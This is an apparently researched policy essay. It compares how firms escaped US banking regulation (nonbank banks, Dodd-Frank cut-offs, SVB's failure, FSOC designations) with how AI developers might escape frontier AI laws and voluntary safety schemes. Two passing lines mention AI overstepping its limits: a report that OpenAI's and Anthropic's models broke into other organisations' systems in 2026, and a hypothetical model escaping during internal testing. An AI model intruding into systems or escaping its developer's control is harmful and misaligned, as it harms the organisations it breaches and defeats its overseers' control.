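American firms have found ways around banking rules since the early years of the republic. In 1799, New York State chartered the Manhattan Company to supply water, but a clause let it use its spare capital for "monied transactions", and it became a bank. In 1865, Congress put a 10 per cent tax on state banks' paper money, and those banks survived by letting customers pay with cheques instead.

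The "nonbank banks" of the 1980s are an instructive case for anyone drafting an AI law. In 1970, for the purpose of regulating banks' parent companies, Congress defined a bank as an institution that both accepted deposits withdrawable on demand and made commercial loans. An institution that gave up either activity escaped the definition. Gulf and Western, a conglomerate that sold car parts and sugar, bought a bank that had got rid of its commercial loans, and the Federal Reserve ruled that the institution was no longer a bank under this definition.

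Companies had filed 53 applications for nonbank banks before April 1984, and they filed another 388 in the next 14 months. Congress closed the gap in 1987 but let existing nonbank banks stay outside the rules. The upper tier of California's AI law has a similar two-part definition. It covers only developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a developer can stay out of that tier by remaining below either threshold.

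These cases fit the finding by Vardoulakis and colleagues that the American perimeter has always been porous. In a Federal Reserve note, they identify arguably four financial crises since the 1980s, each with important sources of stress outside the perimeter. Di Lucido and her two co-authors reach much the same conclusion in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*. The two studies are not independent, because all three also worked on the note, but the legal changes they describe are a matter of record.

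Reforms have often made the regulatory perimeter more complicated. Since the 1980s, Congress has tended to add narrow categories of firm instead of revising broad terms such as "bank". The Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 crisis, added more than 80 of these categories. Vardoulakis and colleagues warn that a careful firm can now arrange its business to fall under some kinds of regulation rather than others.

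### What carries over to AI

AI developers covered by safety rules could lose business to uncovered competitors, much as banks did. A company that uses a model through an online interface can often switch to another supplier within days, and researchers can change employers or start their own laboratory. How many would move depends on how burdensome the rules are. The reports California requires are cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue, so they give customers and staff little reason to leave, but a law that delayed each release by several months would give them much more.

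Whether customers move to less regulated providers also depends on how good the alternatives are. To a saver in 1906, a deposit at a trust company was about as useful as one at a bank and paid more interest. A customer who needs the best available model may not accept a cheaper one that is several months behind, but a customer with routine work probably will. For now, Moonshot and Z.ai seem more likely to be growing because of their low prices and downloadable weights than because customers want to avoid safety rules.

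Covered developers can also move some of their own work outside the regulatory perimeter, as banks did with their investment vehicles. A developer that wanted to avoid framework duties could release more models like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is below California's compute threshold, though there is no sign that OpenAI kept it there for that reason.

The crisis stage of Goodhart's argument applies poorly to AI. A trust whose depositors left had to sell its loans, which lowered prices and put pressure on other firms. An AI developer whose customers leave loses revenue, but this does not make its model more dangerous or force other developers to sell anything. A dangerous model can also do great harm while its developer is thriving.

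A financial panic has warning signs, such as a jump in interest rates and queues of depositors, and a lender with enough money can often stop it. Knickerbocker reopened five months after it closed. But once a developer has released dangerous model weights, no equivalent of a central bank can recall them. American lawmakers have usually extended the perimeter of financial regulation after a disaster. Waiting for a disaster is a much worse policy when the harm may be irreversible.

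Financial regulators could also offer emergency loans, which firms outside their supervision badly needed. In September 2008, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley accepted Federal Reserve supervision within a single weekend because it came with more secure access to these loans. An AI developer in trouble would have no similar reason to ask for coverage under a frontier AI law.

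## What did size cut-offs and case-by-case designation achieve in finance?

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted the Federal Reserve to supervise important financial firms before they got into trouble. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up two ways to select them. Banks with more than $50 billion of assets automatically faced stricter rules, and a new council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), could designate other financial firms one at a time. The council has not designated any firm for more than a decade. Of the three large banks that failed in 2023, two were outside the stricter rules because of their legal form, and the third had not yet had to meet most of them.

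### The cut-off for banks

Before the crisis, American banks mostly followed the same safety rules whatever their size (Labonte 2023, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*). Dodd-Frank required the Fed to set stricter standards for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital and more assets they could sell quickly. They also had to undergo stress tests of whether they would survive a severe recession, and write a "living will" explaining how to wind the bank down if it failed.

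In 2018, Congress raised the automatic cut-off to $250 billion and let the Fed decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose lighter rules for most of them.

| Bank's assets | Under the 2010 Act | After the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion | Stricter rules, automatically | Exempt from most of them |
| $100–250 billion | Stricter rules, automatically | At the Fed's discretion |
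| Over $250 billion | Stricter rules, automatically | Stricter rules, automatically |

Supporters said the change better matched the rules to the risk each bank posed. Opponents expected the banks to keep most of the savings while the public bore the extra risk. Vardoulakis and colleagues count 18 new regulatory categories in the 2018 Act and no repeals, so the change did not simplify the law.

### Silicon Valley Bank outgrows its category

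Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers raised a lot of money from investors, and had about $212 billion of assets when it failed. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their cash.

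The cut-off applied to a bank's average assets over four quarters, which gave fast-growing banks extra time. A bank that triples in size over two years at a steady rate grows by about 15 per cent a quarter. By the time its four-quarter average reaches $100 billion, it has about $121 billion in assets. Many of the rules then had transition periods too.

| Date | What happened, or would have happened |
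|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Fed raises its line for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the Fed's large-bank group |
| June 2021 | SVB's average assets pass $100 billion |
| July 2022 | Rules on managing liquidity (ready access to cash) start to apply, and SVB repeatedly fails its own stress test |
| 10 March 2023 | **SVB fails** |
| October 2023 | A reduced version of the standard liquidity ratio would have applied |
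| 2024 | SVB would have had its first stress test by the Fed |

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

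Two days after California's bank regulator closed SVB, federal officials invoked an emergency power known as the systemic risk exception. Normally the FDIC must deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The exception let it also protect SVB's uninsured depositors, because officials judged that the usual approach would endanger the financial system. They treated SVB as systemically relevant even though it was $38 billion below the size at which Congress had kept the stricter rules automatic. Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and officials feared that the run would spread. In calmer times, a bank of SVB's size might have failed without a rescue.

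### What the Fed said about its own role

In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's board and managers first, then supervisors who had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had moved too slowly once they did. It also found that its own response to the 2018 Act, together with a change in policy towards banks, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

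Much of the evidence is about supervision. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors rated its liquidity "strong" in May 2021 and did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

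Raising the cut-off for large-bank supervision delayed the Fed's higher expectations for SVB by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020 while the bank was growing fast, though this was partly because of the pandemic. When SVB finally joined the large-bank group, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. The new team inherited a satisfactory rating from the old one, and some staff doubted they could reasonably change it so soon.

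Supervisors of smaller banks had also relied on a measure that counted most ordinary deposits as stable. SVB looked safe by that measure, although its depositors were a close network of companies and investors who could all withdraw their money at the same time.

### Would the old rules have saved the bank?

The Federal Reserve also calculated how SVB would have fared under the earlier rules, which applied the fullest liquidity requirements to banks with at least $250 billion of assets *or* $10 billion of foreign exposure. SVB's foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020, so those requirements would have covered it even though its assets were below $250 billion.

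Under the main liquidity rule, a bank must hold enough safe, easily sold assets to cover the withdrawals it would expect in a 30-day crisis. In February 2023, SVB had 83 per cent of what the full rule required, a shortfall of about $14 billion. It would have passed the reduced version that was due to apply to it later that year.

These figures imply that the full rule assumed outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days, whereas SVB was facing more than $140 billion in two days. Another $14 billion of liquid assets would not have stopped a run on that scale. The old rules would also have made SVB subtract $1.9 billion of unrealised bond losses from its capital, but this would have lowered its main capital ratio only from 12.1 to 10.4 per cent, still well above the minimum.

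The stronger argument for the old rules is that they might have prevented the run from starting. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, and the Fed would have tested the bank every year from 2020. Managers might then have raised capital or bought shorter-term bonds in time. According to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Fed accepted in its review that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but said they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

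The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but rejects the blame placed on the 2018 Act. It puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's rapid interest rate increases. In another article, it reports that Daniel Tarullo, who led the Fed's work on regulation under President Obama, also thought that undoing the 2018 changes would not have prevented the collapse. His view carries some weight because he helped build the stricter regime.

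Supervision seems to have failed more than the cut-off did. Officials knew about many of SVB's problems and had enough authority to press harder. But the lower cut-off would have brought in the larger team years earlier, which might have helped more than any of the ratios. Michelle Bowman, who now leads the Fed's bank supervision, has said an outside analysis of the failure is coming, according to American Banker's *Bowman says capital changes will fuel small-business lending*.

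### Avoiding a line by size or legal form

The stricter rules applied to bank holding companies, the companies that own banks. Zions, a Utah bank, merged its holding company into the bank in 2018, reportedly to escape the rules. Because Zions had taken government money during the financial crisis, it needed FSOC's permission to leave, a requirement officials call the "Hotel California" provision. FSOC gave permission after finding no significant risk that Zions could threaten financial stability.

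Signature Bank and First Republic, which failed in 2023 with more than $100 billion of assets each, had no holding company either, so the stricter rules did not cover them. The rules did cover SVB, the third large bank to fail that year, but it was still in its transition period.

The Fed qualifies its calculations about SVB by noting that, if the old rules had stayed, the bank might have limited its assets or foreign exposure to avoid them. A cut-off can change how firms behave, so a calculation that holds their behaviour constant may overstate how many firms the cut-off would cover.

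These cases show that banks can avoid a size cut-off, but not how many do. A fair test would compare the growth of banks approaching $50 billion with that of similar banks further away, before and after the rule took effect. Slower growth near the cut-off might still partly reflect other rules that Dodd-Frank introduced at the same time. Counting the banks just below $50 billion would not be enough, because small banks outnumber large ones with or without the rule.

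### How FSOC could designate a firm

FSOC brings together the heads of the main American financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It can designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer, if the company's financial distress or its activities could threaten the country's financial stability. The Fed then supervises the company and holds it to stricter standards.

The first procedure, adopted in 2012, went roughly like this:

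1. Staff looked for firms with at least $50 billion of assets that also passed another test, such as a large amount of debt.
2. They studied the remaining firms using public information and regulators' records.
3. They told a firm that it was under consideration and asked it for detailed data.
4. The council voted on a proposed designation. Two-thirds of the voting members had to agree, including the Treasury secretary.
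5. The firm received a written explanation and could ask for a hearing.
6. The council held a second vote, again requiring two-thirds and the Treasury secretary.
7. The firm had 30 days to challenge the decision in court, and the council had to reconsider each designation every year.

With all ten voting seats filled, four members could block a designation, and the Treasury secretary could block one alone. This protected firms from hasty decisions, but it also let an administration opposed to designation block designations by withholding votes.

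### Four designations, none left

FSOC designated AIG, two other insurers and General Electric's finance arm. AIG's losses on credit default swaps had led to its rescue in 2008.

| Firm | Designated | Released | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 2013 | 2016 | FSOC withdrew the designation after GE sold most of the business |
| AIG | 2013 | 2017 | FSOC withdrew the designation |
| Prudential | 2013 | 2018 | FSOC withdrew the designation |
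| MetLife | 2014 | 2016 | A federal court struck the designation down |

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge in Washington ruled that FSOC had acted unreasonably in two main ways. FSOC had said in its own guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it had assumed MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It had also ignored what designation would cost the company. The Trump administration did not pursue an appeal.

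The requirement to consider costs is fairly easy to defend, since a designation that weakened an insurer could make it more likely to fail. The likelihood of distress is much harder to estimate. In 2006, an analyst assessing AIG would probably have found a profitable company with an excellent credit rating. FSOC examined what would happen if a company got into distress without first estimating how likely that was. That is a sensible way to choose which companies to supervise, but the council had promised to estimate the likelihood too, and the court held it to that.

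GE Capital may be the one case where designation worked. GE sold businesses until its finance arm no longer seemed dangerous, which is what a lawmaker would want from a firm whose failure could cause a crisis. But GE also had commercial reasons to sell, so the sales can't be credited entirely to designation. Labonte notes that the Fed had not finalised any rules applying the stricter standards to designated firms before the last of them left, and he calls this part of the regime "effectively defunct".

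### Rules that change with the administration

Congress has left the council's power in place, but administrations have repeatedly changed how they intend to use it. Under guidance issued in 2019, during the first Trump administration, FSOC was to deal with risky activities across a market before considering any single firm. The Biden administration made designation easier by replacing that guidance in 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). In December 2025, staff presented the council with possible revisions to the guidance (regreport.info, *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms*, 2025).

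On 25 March 2026, FSOC proposed guidance that would largely restore its 2019 approach and, in the words of Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation. The council would have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely a firm was to get into serious trouble, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) link to the MetLife ruling. For the first time, it would also consider obstacles to economic growth when identifying risks to financial stability. KPMG (2026) describe an "off-ramp" under which FSOC could tell a firm how to reduce a risk and so avoid designation.

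The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of its next reported meeting on 29 September, records votes on the budget and minutes but none on the guidance. The 2023 guidance therefore appears to remain in force, though it has made little practical difference. The council has not designated a firm in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

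### A number or a judgment?

A bank can tell from its assets whether a cut-off covers it. FSOC's test gave firms far less certainty, and the first designations came about three years after Dodd-Frank passed. An asset cut-off is therefore much better for a rule that has to cover many firms quickly.

But a fixed cut-off gets out of date. In January 2026, Bowman suggested tying bank cut-offs to nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation. That would raise them by 41.8 per cent, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion cut-off would become about $142 billion and the $250 billion cut-off about $355 billion. Two banks, Synchrony and Flagstar, would drop out of the large-bank group.

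A House package would introduce indexing, and Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reports a Senate bill with the same aim. The Fed also plans to raise its own thresholds as part of a wider change to supervision, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

Indexing stops inflation and growth from gradually pushing more banks over the threshold, but it cannot make size a better measure of risk. Bowman herself complains that a fixed asset threshold ignores a bank's activities, Banking Dive reports. SVB, with $212 billion in assets, would still have fallen between the indexed lower and upper thresholds, and its risk would still have come from its depositors and bonds.

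The 2018 Act tried to combine the two tools by giving the Fed discretion over banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed could have applied stricter liquidity rules to a bank like SVB, but it had already decided to treat most banks of that size more lightly. Its staff were reluctant to apply large-bank standards early because they knew policymakers did not want them to. The political pressure that raises a cut-off can also make officials unwilling to use their discretion.

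### What carries over to AI

The $500 million revenue threshold in the American AI laws shares the weaknesses of the bank cut-offs and is also a poorer measure of risk. A bank's assets give a rough idea of how much other people could lose if it failed, but revenue is a much weaker guide to what a model could do if misused. Since bank regulators could misjudge SVB even with a fairly relevant measure, an attorney general should not assume that a developer with revenue below $500 million is harmless.

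Inflation will slowly lower the real value of the revenue cut-off, as it did with the cut-offs for banks, and indexing could correct that. Indexing would not address the computing power needed for a given AI ability, which is falling faster. Political pressure may also resemble that in banking, where most proposals would raise the cut-offs. California's legislators raised their revenue cut-off before SB 53 passed.

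AI laws handle transition periods better than bank rules did. Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days, whereas SVB could expect to wait more than two years for its first Fed stress test. That delay was tolerable for a bank growing at a normal rate, but an AI lab could train several generations of models in that time.

The EU's power to designate AI models avoids one of FSOC's problems because the duties for models with systemic risk already exist, so a designated developer would not have to wait for the regulator to write them. MetLife's victory is also not a precedent in European courts. An American legislature that wanted to create a similar power should say in the statute whether officials must estimate the likelihood of harm and weigh the cost to the developer. Otherwise a court may decide, and a new kind of model may have no record of past failures from which to estimate that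 likelihood.

Speed matters more in AI than it did for insurers. MetLife changed little during a long investigation, but an AI developer could replace a model before it was designated, even if the procedure took only one year. FSOC also started from a list of firms that had at least $50 billion in assets and published detailed accounts. A regulator looking for a small laboratory with a dangerous biology model would have no such list.

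Designated financial firms could get their designation lifted by selling businesses or borrowing less. The developer of a closed model can similarly restrict access or strengthen its safeguards. If a developer has already published a model's weights, designation could help only with the next model.

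## Why do AI developers join or refuse voluntary safety schemes?

Designation is slow partly because a regulator has to find the firm and then prove its case. A voluntary scheme avoids both steps because developers come forward themselves, but they will usually do so only if they expect to benefit from joining.

Joining a voluntary safety scheme may give a developer more certainty about what the law requires, easier access to some customers, a better reputation and a say in future rules. But the developer also pays for tests and staff, may have to delay releases, and discloses information that competitors or people suing it could use. A rival that stays out avoids these burdens and can release its models sooner.

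### A choice between two companies

Suppose two AI companies each make $100 million a year in profit and neither belongs to a safety scheme. Joining costs a company $10 million a year. Each company that joins reduces accidents and increases public trust, which is worth $8 million a year to *both* companies. But joining also delays releases, so if only one company joins, it loses $15 million of profit to the other.

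| Yearly profit ($m) | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A 106, B 106 | A 83, B 123 |
| **A stays out** | A 123, B 83 | A 100, B 100 |

Both companies would earn more if both joined the scheme than if neither did. But each earns $17 million more by staying out, whatever the other does, so neither joins.

Now suppose that a company outside the scheme pays a penalty of $20 million a year.

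| Yearly profit ($m) | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A 106, B 106 | A 83, B 103 |
| **A stays out** | A 103, B 83 | A 80, B 80 |

Each company now earns $3 million more by joining, whatever the other does. Both join, and nobody pays the penalty. Any penalty above $17 million has this effect:

penalty > cost of joining + profit lost to an outsider − own gain from joining = 10 + 15 − 8

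If a company thinks it has only a 50% chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed $34 million. A $20 million benefit for members would work as well, but someone would have to provide it every year.

The result depends heavily on the $15 million in profit. If customers preferred the safer company, that profit would move to the company that joined, and joining would be profitable even without a penalty. The cost of joining also matters. A company that already meets the scheme's requirements has almost nothing to pay and no releases to delay, so it joins for the $8 million. A scheme can therefore attract many members by requiring very little, much as Congress attracted state banks to the Federal Reserve in 1917 by relaxing the membership terms.

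### The EU Code of Practice

Developers that don't sign Europe's voluntary code must still comply with the AI Act or face penalties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

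A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this in some other way. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signatories still have their duties under the Act, as Kroet (2025) points out, so the code doesn't change which companies the Act covers.

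Signing also brings some influence. The AI Office chairs a task force of signatories, which first met in January 2026 and coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). This influence could be valuable because the code is a temporary tool until Europe adopts formal technical standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

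Kroet reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. If Kaplan was right, signing would not have provided legal certainty, the main benefit the Commission was offering. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which it said it supported, because it considered the copyright provisions an overreach. A developer may therefore refuse part of a scheme for reasons unrelated to safety. The Commission probably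 gained a signatory to the safety chapter by letting companies sign the chapters separately.

Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The complaint has some merit, since the code is not entirely optional if developers who refuse it face closer scrutiny under a law with large fines. But that pressure is probably also why so many large developers signed.

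### Federal review before release

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

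A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and can help choose which partners get it early. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

The test measures capability, so it could cover a distilled model that used too little compute to fall under California's law. It would cover Developer I's biology model only if that model was also good at hacking. Coverage may be narrower than the order allows. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a report that officials would vet only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

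The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August and briefed companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the briefing, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had warned beforehand that a company that missed the briefing could have trouble deciding whether to take part, because it might not know what the review involved.

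Companies don't have to disclose whether they take part, so outsiders can't tell which ones do, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Attendance at the August meeting doesn't show that the other companies have submitted anything.

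This secrecy weakens the reputational reason to join, because customers can't prefer a reviewed model if they don't know which models the government has reviewed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. The Semafor column that describes the narrower coverage is less critical. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review is useful mainly because it gives the government early notice of new capabilities.

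Developers may gain customers by taking part. President Trump's executive order on government review of AI models directs officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities access covered models where appropriate, although it doesn't limit this help to models that have gone through review. The law firm Taft says in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation could also become an industry norm.

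Developers that fear government action outside the scheme also have a strong reason to volunteer, even though the order contains no penalty for refusing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the export directive took Fable 5 offline. ARI reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

### The White House Accord

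On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company is supposed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also hire an independent auditor or evaluator and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

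Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. The newspaper gives no reason. Microsoft and Amazon have both signed the EU code, so their absence from the accord is poor evidence that they oppose voluntary schemes.

*Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Meta had refused a detailed European code tied to a law with fines, then led the work on a one-page American document with no penalties or timetable. The American accord was much less burdensome to join. It also offered its drafters some influence, since it mentions that its measures might later become law.

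The newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories already had all these controls and were writing future rules they would meet from the start, while smaller competitors and open-weight developers would have to pay for new auditors and committees. The concern about the signatories' influence over future rules is reasonable, but some of them evidently did not yet have all the controls. On 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The public can check whether companies meet these dates, but a company that misses one faces no penalty.

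### Company safety frameworks

Some developers had adopted safety frameworks before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the promise later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. At least eight of the twenty companies that made the promise had not, including Z.ai, which had made it under its earlier name, Zhipu.

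METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also compared what the frameworks contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
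| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they could change their frameworks, but a third of them set no conditions for halting development. Companies that set such conditions can later relax them. ARI claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their commitments. It gives no examples, but two cases are on record. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Transformer, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

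Both changes make a company's caution depend on what its rivals do, as we would expect if developers fear losing business to less careful competitors. One argument for such conditions is that a pause by one developer may do little good if another releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But if every developer adopts them, the least careful one can lower everyone's standards. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer is still free to rewrite it.

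### Liability protection and government contracts

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a much stronger reason to join. The government would license and audit private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. A certified developer would have to meet the body's safety standards and pass a yearly audit. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer.

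Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, argues that lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse of a technology as general as AI. Fraud victims can't sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a phone. If developers aren't protected from such lawsuits, he expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, which will often be the model's developer even if a business using the model was more to blame.

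The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, so a company could still be liable if its model escaped during an internal test. Several private bodies would compete to certify developers, who might choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection.

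In the two-company example, a developer joins only if the benefit of membership is worth more than $17 million a year. If it expects a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion for a customer's misuse, protection from that liability is worth about $20 million a year, so it joins. But a company with only $100 million of assets can't lose more than that, so the same protection is worth at most $2 million a year to it. A foreign laboratory with no assets in the United States may gain even less.

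Ball considers weaker forms of legal protection for certified developers. One would cover only incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Another would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims try to prove otherwise. He accepts that offering this presumption instead of full protection might lead some companies not to join.

ARI wants compliance to be compulsory and doesn't want it to shield developers from liability. With a shield, a victim of misuse would lose the chance to recover money from the company most able to pay. Ball replies that higher standards would prevent more of the harm. That is plausible if the certifiers are strict, but much less so if they depend on developers' fees and developers can easily switch between them.

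A government could instead buy AI only from certified developers. This would not reduce victims' rights, and it would appeal to any company that earns a lot from public contracts, but not to a laboratory with no product or a foreign developer that gives its weights away.

### Which developers stay out

The membership lists show which developers these schemes have attracted so far.

| Developer | EU code | White House Accord | Framework in METR's count |
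|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No |

A "no" doesn't always mean that the developer refused to sign. The accord came out of a White House lunch, and nothing suggests that the Chinese developers had a chance to join.

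The developers with the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, appear in every column, although membership didn't stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026. Critics of voluntary schemes often argue that the riskiest developers are the least likely to join. The argument is wrong about these three, but it is much stronger for developers whose models anyone can run without safeguards, or whose work outsiders can't see. Neither the leading Chinese open-weight developers nor Safe Superintelligence appears in any column.

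Voluntary schemes also tend to attract companies that already meet most of their requirements, since those companies have to change the least to join. A long list of members may therefore overstate how much a scheme has changed. Liability protection could partly reverse this tendency, because careless developers are more likely to be sued and so gain more from protection. But the certifier would then have to make those developers improve or turn them away. The SEC's voluntary programme offered a valuable benefit that attracted investment banks, but it didn't correct the weaknesses that ruined Bear Stearns.

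Larger rewards for members won't do much to attract developers that have little to gain from them. Safe Superintelligence had no customers to reassure in its first year, and Moonshot can't take back the weights it has published. For companies like these, a penalty large enough to change their decision would probably have to be imposed by law.

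## Would compulsory membership of an industry body close the gap?

Congress could create such a penalty by forbidding companies from releasing a frontier model unless they belong to an industry body and obey its rules. American stockbrokers already work under a similar arrangement, and in 2026 several people proposed copying it for AI.

### How FINRA works

The brokers' body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. The SEC, whose voluntary programme for investment banks ended in 2008, supervises FINRA.

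More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, a firm that trades securities for customers can register only with FINRA, while a company listing its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA's rules cover matters such as fraud, record-keeping and staff supervision. A major rule change goes through public comment and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

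Joseph Hoefer, who works for a public affairs firm, notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. In the 1930s, Congress let stock exchanges and then other securities dealers largely govern themselves, while the SEC kept powers in reserve. In 1975, it gave the SEC much more control over their rules, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

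Brokers that stayed out of the industry body before 1983 still had a supervisor, as did banks outside the Federal Reserve. The SEC oversaw these brokers directly under a programme called SECO, short for "SEC only", so they had to follow the government's rules even though they avoided those set by their competitors.

### Four designs for AI

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June with a plan for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July.

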